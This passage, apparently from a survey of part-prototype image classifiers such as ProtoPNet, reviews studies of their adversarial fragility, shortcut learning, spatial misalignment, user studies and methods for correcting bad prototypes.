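To test the first, they took a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They then chose a different place, such as the stomach, and searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match there. If *S* is the set of patches where the prototype originally matched, *T* the set of target patches, and *s*(**z**) the prototype's similarity score at patch **z**, the search maximizes

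$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\mathbf{z}\in T}s(\mathbf{z})-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\mathbf{z}\in S}s(\mathbf{z}).$$

The search takes 40 steps and can change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In the printed examples, the network still classified the species correctly, but the head prototype now matched the stomach, in one case with a higher score than it originally had on the head.

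Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how often the attack works by trying it on the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. They repeated the test after adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it.

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy | Photographs where the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
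| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The attack counted as a success if it moved any of the five prototypes, so these rates overstate how easily it moves a particular one. Also, a prototype counted as moved if its new location merely scored higher than the old one, whose score the attack itself lowers. The remedy lowered accuracy by about 20 points and still left more than a quarter of the photographs vulnerable.

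The two losses neither cause this fault nor prevent it. The separation loss pushes patches away only from prototypes of other classes, so it doesn't separate a cardinal's stomach from a cardinal's head prototype. A close match anywhere on the bird is enough to make the cluster loss small. Both losses are also computed only on the training photographs, and neither limits how far a slight alteration to a photograph can move a patch vector.

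Hoffmann and colleagues accept the reply that ordinary neural networks are just as easy to mislead. The explanation is also faithful to the computation, because the network did calculate a high similarity between the stomach and the head prototype. But a reader can't learn much about birds from such a match.

### Compression marks that the explanation does not show

To test whether patches that look alike get similar scores, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their photographs as low-quality JPEGs, which left faint marks that people barely notice. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixed collection and tested them on photographs compressed in the same way, then on the originals.

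| Backbone | Accuracy with the same 100 species compressed | Accuracy on the original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The test photographs of the other 100 species were the same both times. If the networks classified about 80% of those correctly, their accuracy on the affected species must have fallen to between 9% and 18%. With the marks present, the networks were 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ProtoPNets, probably because the marks narrowed the choice to half of the species. The explanations still showed heads and wings, so a reader could not tell from them that compression mattered.

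The cluster and separation losses reward prototypes that represent compression marks. All training photographs of an affected species have these marks, while photographs of half the other species do not. If the backbone encodes the marks, patches from an affected species can lie close to prototypes of their own species and far from those of every species with uncompressed photographs. The cross-entropy loss also rewards using the marks, so a network trained without the cluster and separation losses would probably use them too.

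This problem is easier to fix. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, accuracy on the originals was 76% to 78%, and the scores changed much less between the original and compressed versions of a photograph. They describe their findings as a call for caution rather than a rejection of the method. A nonsensical match is easy to spot on a bird but much harder on a medical scan.

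### Whether a prototype marks the same part every time

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) defined the two scores that most later papers report. Both start with a list of the annotated bird parts inside a 72 × 72 pixel box around the point where a prototype responds most strongly.

For the consistency score, let *a*ⱼₖ be the share of test photographs of prototype *j*'s species in which the box contains part *k*. The prototype counts as consistent if at least one part reaches 80%, and the score is the percentage of consistent prototypes:

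$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{100}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_k a_{jk}\ge 0.8\big],$$

where *M* is the number of prototypes, and the bold 1 equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. For a species with 30 test photographs, a prototype whose box contains the beak in 24 of them is consistent, while one that manages only 23 is not.

To compute the stability score, Huang and colleagues add random noise to each test photograph and place the box again. The score is the percentage of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts as before, averaged over all prototypes.

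They compared the original ProtoPNet with a revised version that scores patches by inner product instead of distance, adds an orthogonality loss and uses different training settings. They then added two components, score aggregation and feature alignment. Score aggregation calculates each class total from only that class's prototypes. Feature alignment makes the similarities between patches in a deep layer resemble those in an early layer, where each patch depends on a small area of the photograph. Each cell gives the consistency score, then the stability score.

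| Backbone | Original ProtoPNet | Revised ProtoPNet | With both components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 15.1 / 53.8 | 52.9 / 66.3 | 70.6 / 72.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 28.3 / 56.7 | 50.7 / 65.7 | 62.1 / 70.8 |
| VGG-19 | 31.6 / 60.4 | 44.6 / 56.9 | 56.5 / 63.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.9 / 58.9 | 52.9 / 59.1 | 68.1 / 67.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 21.2 / 58.2 | 56.3 / 61.5 | 72.0 / 71.8 |

With every backbone, more than two thirds of the original ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. The full revised model did much better and was 4.5 to 7.1 points more accurate. Both models use the cluster and separation losses, so these losses alone don't determine whether prototypes are consistent. However, according to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, the revised model leaves out projection, so its prototypes are not exact copies of real patches.

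One of Huang and colleagues' examples suggests that separating classes can be harmful. A prototype of the chipping sparrow tends to match the wing, but training also requires it to ignore the almost identical wing of the field sparrow. They attribute the conflict to the last layer, where a match with one species lowers the totals of others. Score aggregation removes the links that cause this. With that change, the average number of similar prototypes that each prototype had in other classes rose from 3.9 to 8.5 with ResNet-34 and from 6.2 to 11.8 with DenseNet-121. Both versions used the separation loss, so much of the pressure to keep similar-looking parts apart must have come through the last layer.

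Besides ignoring duplicates, the consistency score can reject good prototypes. If a part is hidden in more than a fifth of a species' photographs, a prototype for that part can't reach the 80% threshold, however reliably it detects the part when visible. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* corrects for this by counting only photographs in which the part is visible. It also criticizes the fixed box size, which ignores how much of the photograph a patch depends on.

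### A patch depends on more than the box around it

A convolutional layer calculates each value from a small neighborhood of the layer below, so after many layers each value depends on a large area of the photograph, called its receptive field. ProtoPNet's heat maps place each patch's score at the matching position in the photograph, as if the patch depended only on the pixels there, and a box marks the highest 5% of values. But in most backbones that researchers have used for these networks, the average receptive field is the entire photograph. The smallest average, in VGG-19, is about 70% of the photograph.

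The receptive field shows which pixels can influence a patch, but not how much they do. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured that influence with an attack. For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around its strongest responses. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 steps chosen to lower the score. If the score depended only on the contents of the box, these alterations would have no effect.

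The table shows how far the box moved (100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes), how much the score dropped, and how accuracy changed. The last two rows show results for ProtoPNet with remedies added.

| Design | Box moved | Score dropped | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
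| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet with masking | 16.7% | 5.0% | 78.6% → 77.0% |
| ProtoPNet with masking and alignment loss | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |

ProtoTree has neither a cluster loss nor a separation loss, yet its boxes moved slightly more than ProtoPNet's and its accuracy fell the most. The fault can therefore occur without either loss. The backbone matters, since ProtoPNet's score dropped by only 7.0% with VGG-16, which has a smaller receptive field than the ResNet-34 in the table.

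The remedies also leave both losses in place. Masking covers random rectangles of the training photographs with gray or noise, so the network learns to work without distant context. The alignment loss compares the similarity maps for each photograph and for a copy with everything outside the box blacked out, and penalizes differences between them. It increases training time by about 40%. Masking alone achieved much of the improvement and raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

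The drop in score exaggerates ProtoPNet's disadvantage against TesNet, because the two designs use different scales. If an attack increases a squared distance from 0.01 to 0.04, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls by 29%. For vectors of length 1, the same change lowers a cosine score from 0.995 to 0.980, or only 1.5%. But ProtoPNet also did worse on rankings, which don't depend on the scale. After the attack, an average of 13.5 additional prototypes from other classes outscored the chosen prototype in ProtoPNet, against 2.9 in TesNet.

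When Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's orthogonality loss and its loss for separating class subspaces, the drop in score shrank from 3.4% to 1.6%, so these losses don't explain TesNet's robustness. The researchers attribute it to TesNet's similarity function. Their attack shows how much the surroundings can matter in the worst case, but not in an ordinary photograph.

### Drawing more accurate maps

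Instead of changing the network, one can try to show more accurately which pixels produced a score. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, developed prototypical relevance propagation, which traces a similarity score backwards through the network. It starts with the patch that matched best and divides the score *s* among the *D* numbers in its vector:

$$R_c=s\,\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k\gamma_k+\varepsilon},\qquad \gamma_c=\frac{1}{(z_c-p_c)^2+\varepsilon}.$$

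The numbers on which the patch and the prototype agree best receive the largest shares of the score. If the squared differences of a two-number vector are 0.01 and 0.04, the shares are about 80% and 20%. The method then works back through the layers, with each unit passing its share to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, until the whole score reaches the pixels. One weakness of dividing the score by agreement is that two numbers close to zero also count as strong agreement, though they may mean only that a feature is absent from both pictures.

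In one test, Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on a photograph collection in which 15% to 20% of the horse pictures have a photographer's watermark. The ordinary heat map for one horse prototype highlighted a lower corner that contained both grass and the watermark, while relevance propagation highlighted the watermark's letters.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* introduces PixPNet, which computes the exact receptive field of every patch and assigns the patch's score to that whole area. Where these areas overlap, PixPNet uses the highest score. It also shortens the backbone so that each patch depends on a smaller part of the photograph.

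Both papers check their maps with a relevance ordering test. The test starts from an image of random noise and restores the real pixels in the map's order of importance until the prototype's similarity score returns to its original value. With a good map, this takes few pixels. The table gives results on uncropped bird photographs, where the backbone ends after the pooling layer or block shown.

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet map | Pixels needed, ordinary map |
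|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50, third block | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 97.8% |

PixPNet's maps are better with every backbone tested, but a small receptive field lowers accuracy by several points. The paper describes PixPNet as the only design that truly ties prototypes to parts of an image. This claim is too strong for its most accurate version, which reaches 81.8% accuracy with a receptive field that covers the entire image.

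The evidence on relevance propagation is mixed. In Gautam and colleagues' own tests, it identified the important pixels better than ordinary heat maps did. In the PixPNet comparison, it needed 25.4% of the pixels with a shortened ResNet-18, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary map. With ResNet-50, however, it needed all of them, slightly more than the ordinary map.

The cluster and separation losses do not directly affect how these maps are drawn, and PixPNet keeps both losses. But the choice of map affects other measurements. For the shortened VGG-16, switching from the ordinary map to PixPNet's raised the consistency score from 44.1 to 69.5 without any change to the network. With ResNet-50, the same switch lowered it from 53.5 to 47.9. A low consistency score can therefore result from a badly placed box as well as from an inconsistent prototype.

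### A shortcut spread over many prototypes

If a network has learned something it shouldn't, a prototype should show it, and deleting that prototype should fix the problem. Gautam and colleagues tested this on five classes of traffic signs, adding a yellow square resembling a sticky note to every stop sign in the training set. The resulting ProtoPNet recognized 100% of stop signs with the square but 6.5% of those without it.

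In the heat maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes appeared to respond to the square. Deleting both cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but it returned to 88.8% once Gautam and colleagues refitted the last layer, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The remaining eight prototypes must have responded to the square as well.

Two variations had similar results. When only half of the stop signs in training had the square, two prototypes again stood out in the heat maps, but deleting them left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. Relevance propagation showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree. In the other variation, 15% of the stop signs had the square and the false label "speed limit", as in a deliberate attack. The network then recognized only 1.0% of stop signs with the square. Deleting the one suspicious prototype raised this to 6.5%,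 and refitting the last layer then lowered it to 2.5%.

A feature that appears in every stop sign and in no other class is almost ideal for both losses, because the patches that contain it can cluster tightly around a prototype and no other class has similar patches. Training also stopped only after the cluster cost had fallen below the separation cost, so the latent space was well organized by the measure these losses use. The cross-entropy loss also rewards encoding the square, so the two losses are not the only reason the prototypes encoded it. However, neither of the two discourages several prototypes from encoding the same feature. If only one prototype had encoded the square, deleting that prototype might have worked.

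Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the training data instead of the network. They grouped the training images automatically by their relevance maps and compared several grouping methods. For each of three contaminated datasets, the best method was 98% to 100% accurate at separating images with the square from images without it. The test was favorable because the researchers knew in advance that there were two groups to find.

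### Three designs under the same conditions

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ResNet-50 backbone and 7 × 7 grid of patches. The first two designs use the cluster and separation losses, while PIP-Net uses neither. They tested the networks on images of birds, cars, animals photographed against different backgrounds than in training, and the animals with attribute labels from their multi-label experiment.

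| Design | Birds | Cars | Animals, new backgrounds | Animal attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 89.9% | 46.3% |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 91.4% | 62.4% |

PIP-Net was the most accurate throughout and did best on most measures of prototype quality. Its five strongest prototypes usually marked different places in an image, whereas ProtoPNet's often marked places close together. Schlinge and colleagues tested robustness by slightly changing the brightness, contrast and color of each image, blurring and compressing it, and adding noise. PIP-Net's scores and locations changed least. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on the animal photographs with new backgrounds than on birds and cars, perhaps because simple features are enough to tell very different animals apart.

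They also tried Chen and colleagues' pruning rule, which is meant to remove prototypes that show background. On birds, it removed an average of 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by about one point. The remaining prototypes still overlapped with the background about as much as before.

These results show that the two losses don't guarantee distinct or robust prototypes. They don't show that the losses do harm, because PIP-Net differs in many other ways, including an alignment loss that rewards something close to what the robustness test measures. The shared test conditions were also unfavorable to all three designs. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than in their original reports. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this mainly to halving the length of the prototype vectors and to how they handled uneven class sizes. PIP-Net was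 tested with a much coarser grid than its usual 28 × 28 patches.

Two of the measures also depend partly on the format of the patch vectors. ProtoPNet's vectors contain only numbers between 0 and 1, and two random vectors of this kind already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. PIP-Net's softmax tends to produce vectors with a single large entry, and two such vectors are nearly at right angles when their large entries are in different positions. Schlinge and colleagues conclude from the small cosine distances between ProtoPNet's vectors that it separates classes poorly, but some of the gap between the two models comes from this difference in format.

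Their version of the consistency score was low for all three designs, which they take as a sign that prototypes mix several bird parts. It averages over all parts, whereas Huang and colleagues' score takes the most frequent one. Under this definition, a prototype that marked the beak in every photograph and nothing else would score only 1/15, or about 7%, while a box large enough to cover the whole bird would score far higher. A prototype can therefore score low whether it mixes several parts or marks one precisely.

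## Studies with people: judging and correcting prototypes

Automatic scores can measure whether a prototype marks the same bird part each time, but not whether a person learns anything useful from the explanation. To test that, researchers need participants, who should preferably be given a question with a right answer.

### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain decisions with heat maps. GradCAM highlights the regions that mattered to an ordinary network, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions. The researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations rather than what they knew about birds.

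In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows results for the bird photographs. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

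| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

ProtoPNet's explanations gave participants some information about whether a prediction was correct. If half the predictions had been correct, participants would have judged about 60% of them correctly, slightly more than with the other three methods. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

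Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. Their design can't quite establish this, because no group judged predictions without explanations. Participants weren't shown species names, so such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some participants may have accepted wrong predictions because they expect computers to be right, or because they were guessing.

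The ProtoPNet study also tested only a simplified explanation. Participants saw the prototypes and the matching regions, but not the similarity scores or weights.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its matched region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value means agreement, but neither was statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence of a gap between human and machine judgments. However, the reported p-values imply only about ten data points, so the tests could have missed even fairly strong agreement.

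Participants nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. Chen and colleagues' largest accuracy loss with ProtoPNet was 3.5 points, below both thresholds. But these were stated preferences, and the explanations often failed to help the same participants spot errors.

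### Do the matched parts look alike?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked simpler questions about more designs. They trained the networks on birds, cars and seven groups of cat-like and dog-like animals from ImageNet. They screened Mechanical Turk workers with a qualification test and used hidden questions to catch careless answers. They also outlined the most strongly activated areas instead of using ProtoPNet's rectangles, which often include areas with little activation.

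In the first task, workers looked at prototypes from two designs and marked either, both or neither as good. A good prototype had to show identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. In the second task, they used the same format to judge whether a prototype and its matched region showed the same thing. In the third, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the network had predicted.

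| Design | Prototype judged good | Prototype and match judged alike | Network's prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

In about 60% of ProtoPNet's comparisons, workers did not think that the image patch looked like the prototype. The researchers had picked the most important prototypes for each decision, so rarely used prototypes can't explain the result. It's hard to say how bad a 40% match rate is without knowing how often workers would see a resemblance in pairs that people had matched by hand.

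The cluster and separation losses don't explain the ranking. ProtoTree uses neither loss. Workers approved of its prototypes more often than ProtoPNet's, but they approved of its matches less often. TesNet uses cosine versions of both losses and did best in both tasks.

The 96% in the last column is compatible with the 40% next to it because workers could guess the prediction without comparing any pictures. Each prototype came with a class number and a score relative to the strongest match. If seven of the ten strongest prototypes belonged to class 12, the answer was probably 12. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes alone gave the same prediction as the complete set. The result shows that people can follow the final addition, but it doesn't show whether the comparisons make sense to them.

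ProtoPool's low score has a similar explanation. Each of its prototypes belongs to several classes, so workers saw three class numbers per prototype. The ten strongest prototypes reproduced only 12% of its decisions on birds, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%.

People who can predict a network's output also can't necessarily tell whether it is correct. Workers who guessed ProtoPNet's prediction 96% of the time might still have accepted many of its mistakes. Ratings of visual similarity don't show whether the output is correct either, because two heads can look alike even if the predicted species is wrong or the score depended on invisible compression marks.

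### Newer studies

*EPIC* (2025) uses prototypes to explain ordinary networks that have already been trained. Participants were confident in correct predictions on ImageNet and bird photographs but, as in earlier work, had trouble identifying wrong ones. In a second study, participants saw explanations for the two classes the network scored highest and identified which one it had chosen more often than expected by chance.

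*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 25 people who saw prototype explanations with 25 who saw none, a comparison that Kim and colleagues lacked. Participants judged an agent that drives a car in a racing game. Prototypes helped them anticipate when the agent would fail, without raising their reported confidence. This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating of appearance. But each prototype represented a whole situation in the game, so the result may not carry over to prototypes that represent parts of photographs.

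*DisParQ* (2026) tests whether people understand an individual prototype. Its 120 participants saw pictures of a prototype and had to choose which of four marked regions in a new image was the one where the model locates that prototype. Researchers can check these answers against the model, which they can't do with ratings.

### Why a hospital label can satisfy both losses

People may be able to recognize a wrong reason for a prediction even if they can't reliably tell whether the prediction itself is wrong. Such reasons can easily end up among the prototypes, because the cluster and separation losses favor any feature that marks a single class, like the yellow square on the stop signs.

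Suppose a network learns to detect a disease from chest X-rays, and all the diseased patients come from a hospital that prints a label in the corner of its images. The squared distance from a prototype of the label to the nearest patch is 0.02 in every diseased image and 0.9 in every healthy image. A prototype of a real shadow on the lung is less reliable. Its distance is 0.02 in 80% of the diseased images and 0.5 in the rest, but it is also 0.02 in the 10% of healthy images that contain a similar shadow.

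| Prototype | Average distance to diseased images | Average distance to healthy images |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital label | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Lung shadow | 0.116 | 0.812 |

The label does better in both columns, so both losses favor it over the shadow.

The separation loss would penalize a prototype that shows the label only if healthy images had the label too. For the same reason, it rewards prototypes of a background that appears with only one class, such as the sea behind an albatross.

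An ordinary network would learn the same shortcut but would not show it as a reason for its decisions. A prototype network shows the label as a picture, so a doctor can see it and object. This works only if the feature is visible and the doctor knows it is irrelevant.

### Marking the relevant regions

The problem arose in practice when Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, applied ProtoPNet to mammograms. The network reached high validation accuracy but used regions without relevant medical information. The task was to classify the edge of a breast mass as sharply bounded, indistinct or spiculated (with radiating spikes). A second step estimated the probability of cancer from these three scores alone.

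A radiologist marked the relevant parts of the edge in 30 images, and the other training images had only a box around the mass. Barnett and colleagues kept the cluster and separation losses and added a penalty:

$$L_{\text{fine}}=\sum_{i}\left(\sum_{j\in C_i}\|\mathbf{m}_i\odot\mathbf{A}_{ij}\|_2+\sum_{j\notin C_i}\|\mathbf{S}_{ij}\|_2\right).$$

**S**ᵢⱼ is the grid of similarity scores between image *i* and prototype *j*, and **A**ᵢⱼ is the same grid enlarged to image size. The mask **m**ᵢ is 0 inside the marked region and 1 outside, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first part penalizes prototypes of the correct class for responding outside the marked region, and the second penalizes prototypes of other classes for responding anywhere.

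The second part has the same purpose as the separation loss, but it covers every patch and every wrong-class prototype rather than only the closest pair. Because it uses similarity scores, it also pushes patches and prototypes apart most strongly when they are close, where the separation loss is weak.

Another change was to average the nine best-matching patches, about 5% of the grid, instead of using only the best one. The table shows results for 78 test images. For the ordinary network, VGG-16, the last two rows use GradCAM heat maps.

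| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Strongest responses inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Strongest responses on the marked edge | 41% | 24% | 21% |

The penalty did not visibly reduce accuracy, although the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Restricting the cancer estimate to the three edge scores may have slightly reduced performance. The area under the curve was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information than the network.

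The responses moved to the mass but often missed the part of the edge that the radiologist considered relevant. The measure also relies on heat maps, which show only approximately where a response is. Barnett and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the system helps radiologists make better decisions.

### Teaching a network to forget

Outlining regions in medical images takes an expert's time, and each outline applies to only one image. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* presents ProtoPDebug, in which a person has the simpler task of judging whether a prototype is acceptable.

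Deleting a bad prototype is a fragile remedy. If training then continues, another prototype can learn the same feature. If the remaining prototypes stay fixed, they may be too poor to replace the one that the network relied on. ProtoPDebug therefore cuts out the rejected image region, stores its latent vector as a forbidden example, and continues training with a forgetting loss:

$$L_{\text{for}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\;\max_{\mathbf{p}\in P_y,\;\mathbf{f}\in F_y}s(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{f}).$$

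Here *v* is the number of classes, *P*_y is the set of prototypes of class *y*, *F*_y is its set of forbidden examples, and *s* is the similarity score. For each class, the loss takes the prototype that best matches a forbidden example and pushes it away from that example. The 2022 preprint of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* describes it as a separation loss that works on whole classes instead of individual images. Like the IAIA-BL penalty, it pushes hardest when the distance is small.

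An optional remembering loss protects features that the user approves of. It finds the approved example and prototype of the same class that match worst and pulls them together. If the user approves both a head and a wing, the formula can have the unwanted effect of pulling the head prototype towards the wing.

The main test with people used five bird species whose backgrounds strongly influenced ProtoPNet. In each round, ten laypeople recruited online saw where each prototype responded most strongly and judged whether the region showed the bird or only the background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time.

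At first, the network had learned prototypes of branches for two species and of sky for a third. After the first correction, it learned a prototype of the sea, another background associated with one species. Participants accepted all prototypes after two rounds of correction. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and the share of activation on the bird rose from 68% to 90%. Accuracy did not fall, but the researchers had chosen species for which backgrounds were a serious problem.

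In a further test, members of the research team corrected a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large gain, but the network was still far from reliable.

ProtoPDebug also needed less supervision than IAIA-BL in a controlled comparison. The researchers added colored squares to the training images of three bird species but not to the test images. With one forbidden example for each square, ProtoPDebug did about as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean images, while IAIA-BL did worse even with a mask for every training image.

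Splitting a flawed prototype is sometimes better than rejecting it. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split an inconsistent prototype by sorting its patches into two concepts. In its user study, participants then judged whether each new prototype was more consistent than the original.

### Choosing a different last layer

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network after each round of feedback. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* avoids this with Proto-RSet, which keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and describes a "Rashomon set", a set of different models with similar performance, by varying only the last layer.

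Let **w*** be the best last-layer weights and ℓ* their training loss. Near this optimum, the loss of other weights **w** is approximately a quadratic function, so the weights with a loss of at most θ satisfy

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)^{\top}\mathbf{H}(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)\le\theta-\ell^*.$$

The matrix **H** contains the second derivatives of the loss. Geometrically, the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the best weights. To remove prototype *j*, Proto-RSet looks for points in the ellipsoid where its weight is zero. The smallest possible increase in the loss is

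$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2(\mathbf{H}^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

If this increase is greater than θ − ℓ*, the set contains no acceptable last layer without the prototype, and the program reports this to the user.

A prototype is easy to remove when another prototype nearly duplicates it. Suppose a class has two prototypes, each with a best weight of 1, and both diagonal entries of **H** are 2. If the prototypes respond to unrelated features and the other entries are 0, removing one raises the loss by 1. If they are near-duplicates and the other entries are 1.9, removing one raises the loss by only 0.10, because the weight of the other rises to 1.95. Removing both raises it by 3.9. So if several prototypes show the hospital label, the first is easy to remove, but the weights of the others rise to compensate until the user removes them too.

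With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, **H** would take up 640 gigabytes. Giving each prototype a weight only for its own class reduces this to 16 megabytes. The paper's figures are eight times as high, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.

In the user study, 31 people corrected a bird classifier that had learned from images with colored squares. Each of 100 species had its own color. The participants removed an average of 81 prototypes in 34 minutes. The researchers then applied the same removals with other methods.

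| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set them to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug, and its effect on accuracy was much more predictable. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy almost as well, but its penalty did not always keep the removed prototypes out of the decision.

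The number of removed prototypes varied widely (standard deviation 45), although everyone had the same instructions. People apparently disagreed about which prototypes showed only a square, or missed many of them. The accuracy figures also don't show that the corrected networks ignored the squares. Proto-RSet guarantees a weight of zero for every removed prototype, but the remaining prototypes may still respond to the same feature, as Gautam and colleagues found with their altered stop signs.

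The researchers also used Proto-RSet on a network that classifies skin lesions. Of its 21 prototypes, ten seemed to duplicate others or to show something other than the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to Proto-RSet, the tenth could not be removed without a substantial loss, and when the researchers removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The network depended on a prototype that looked irrelevant, and a new last layer could not fix that. The user would have to retrain the network or add new prototypes, which Proto-RSet can draw at random from the training images.
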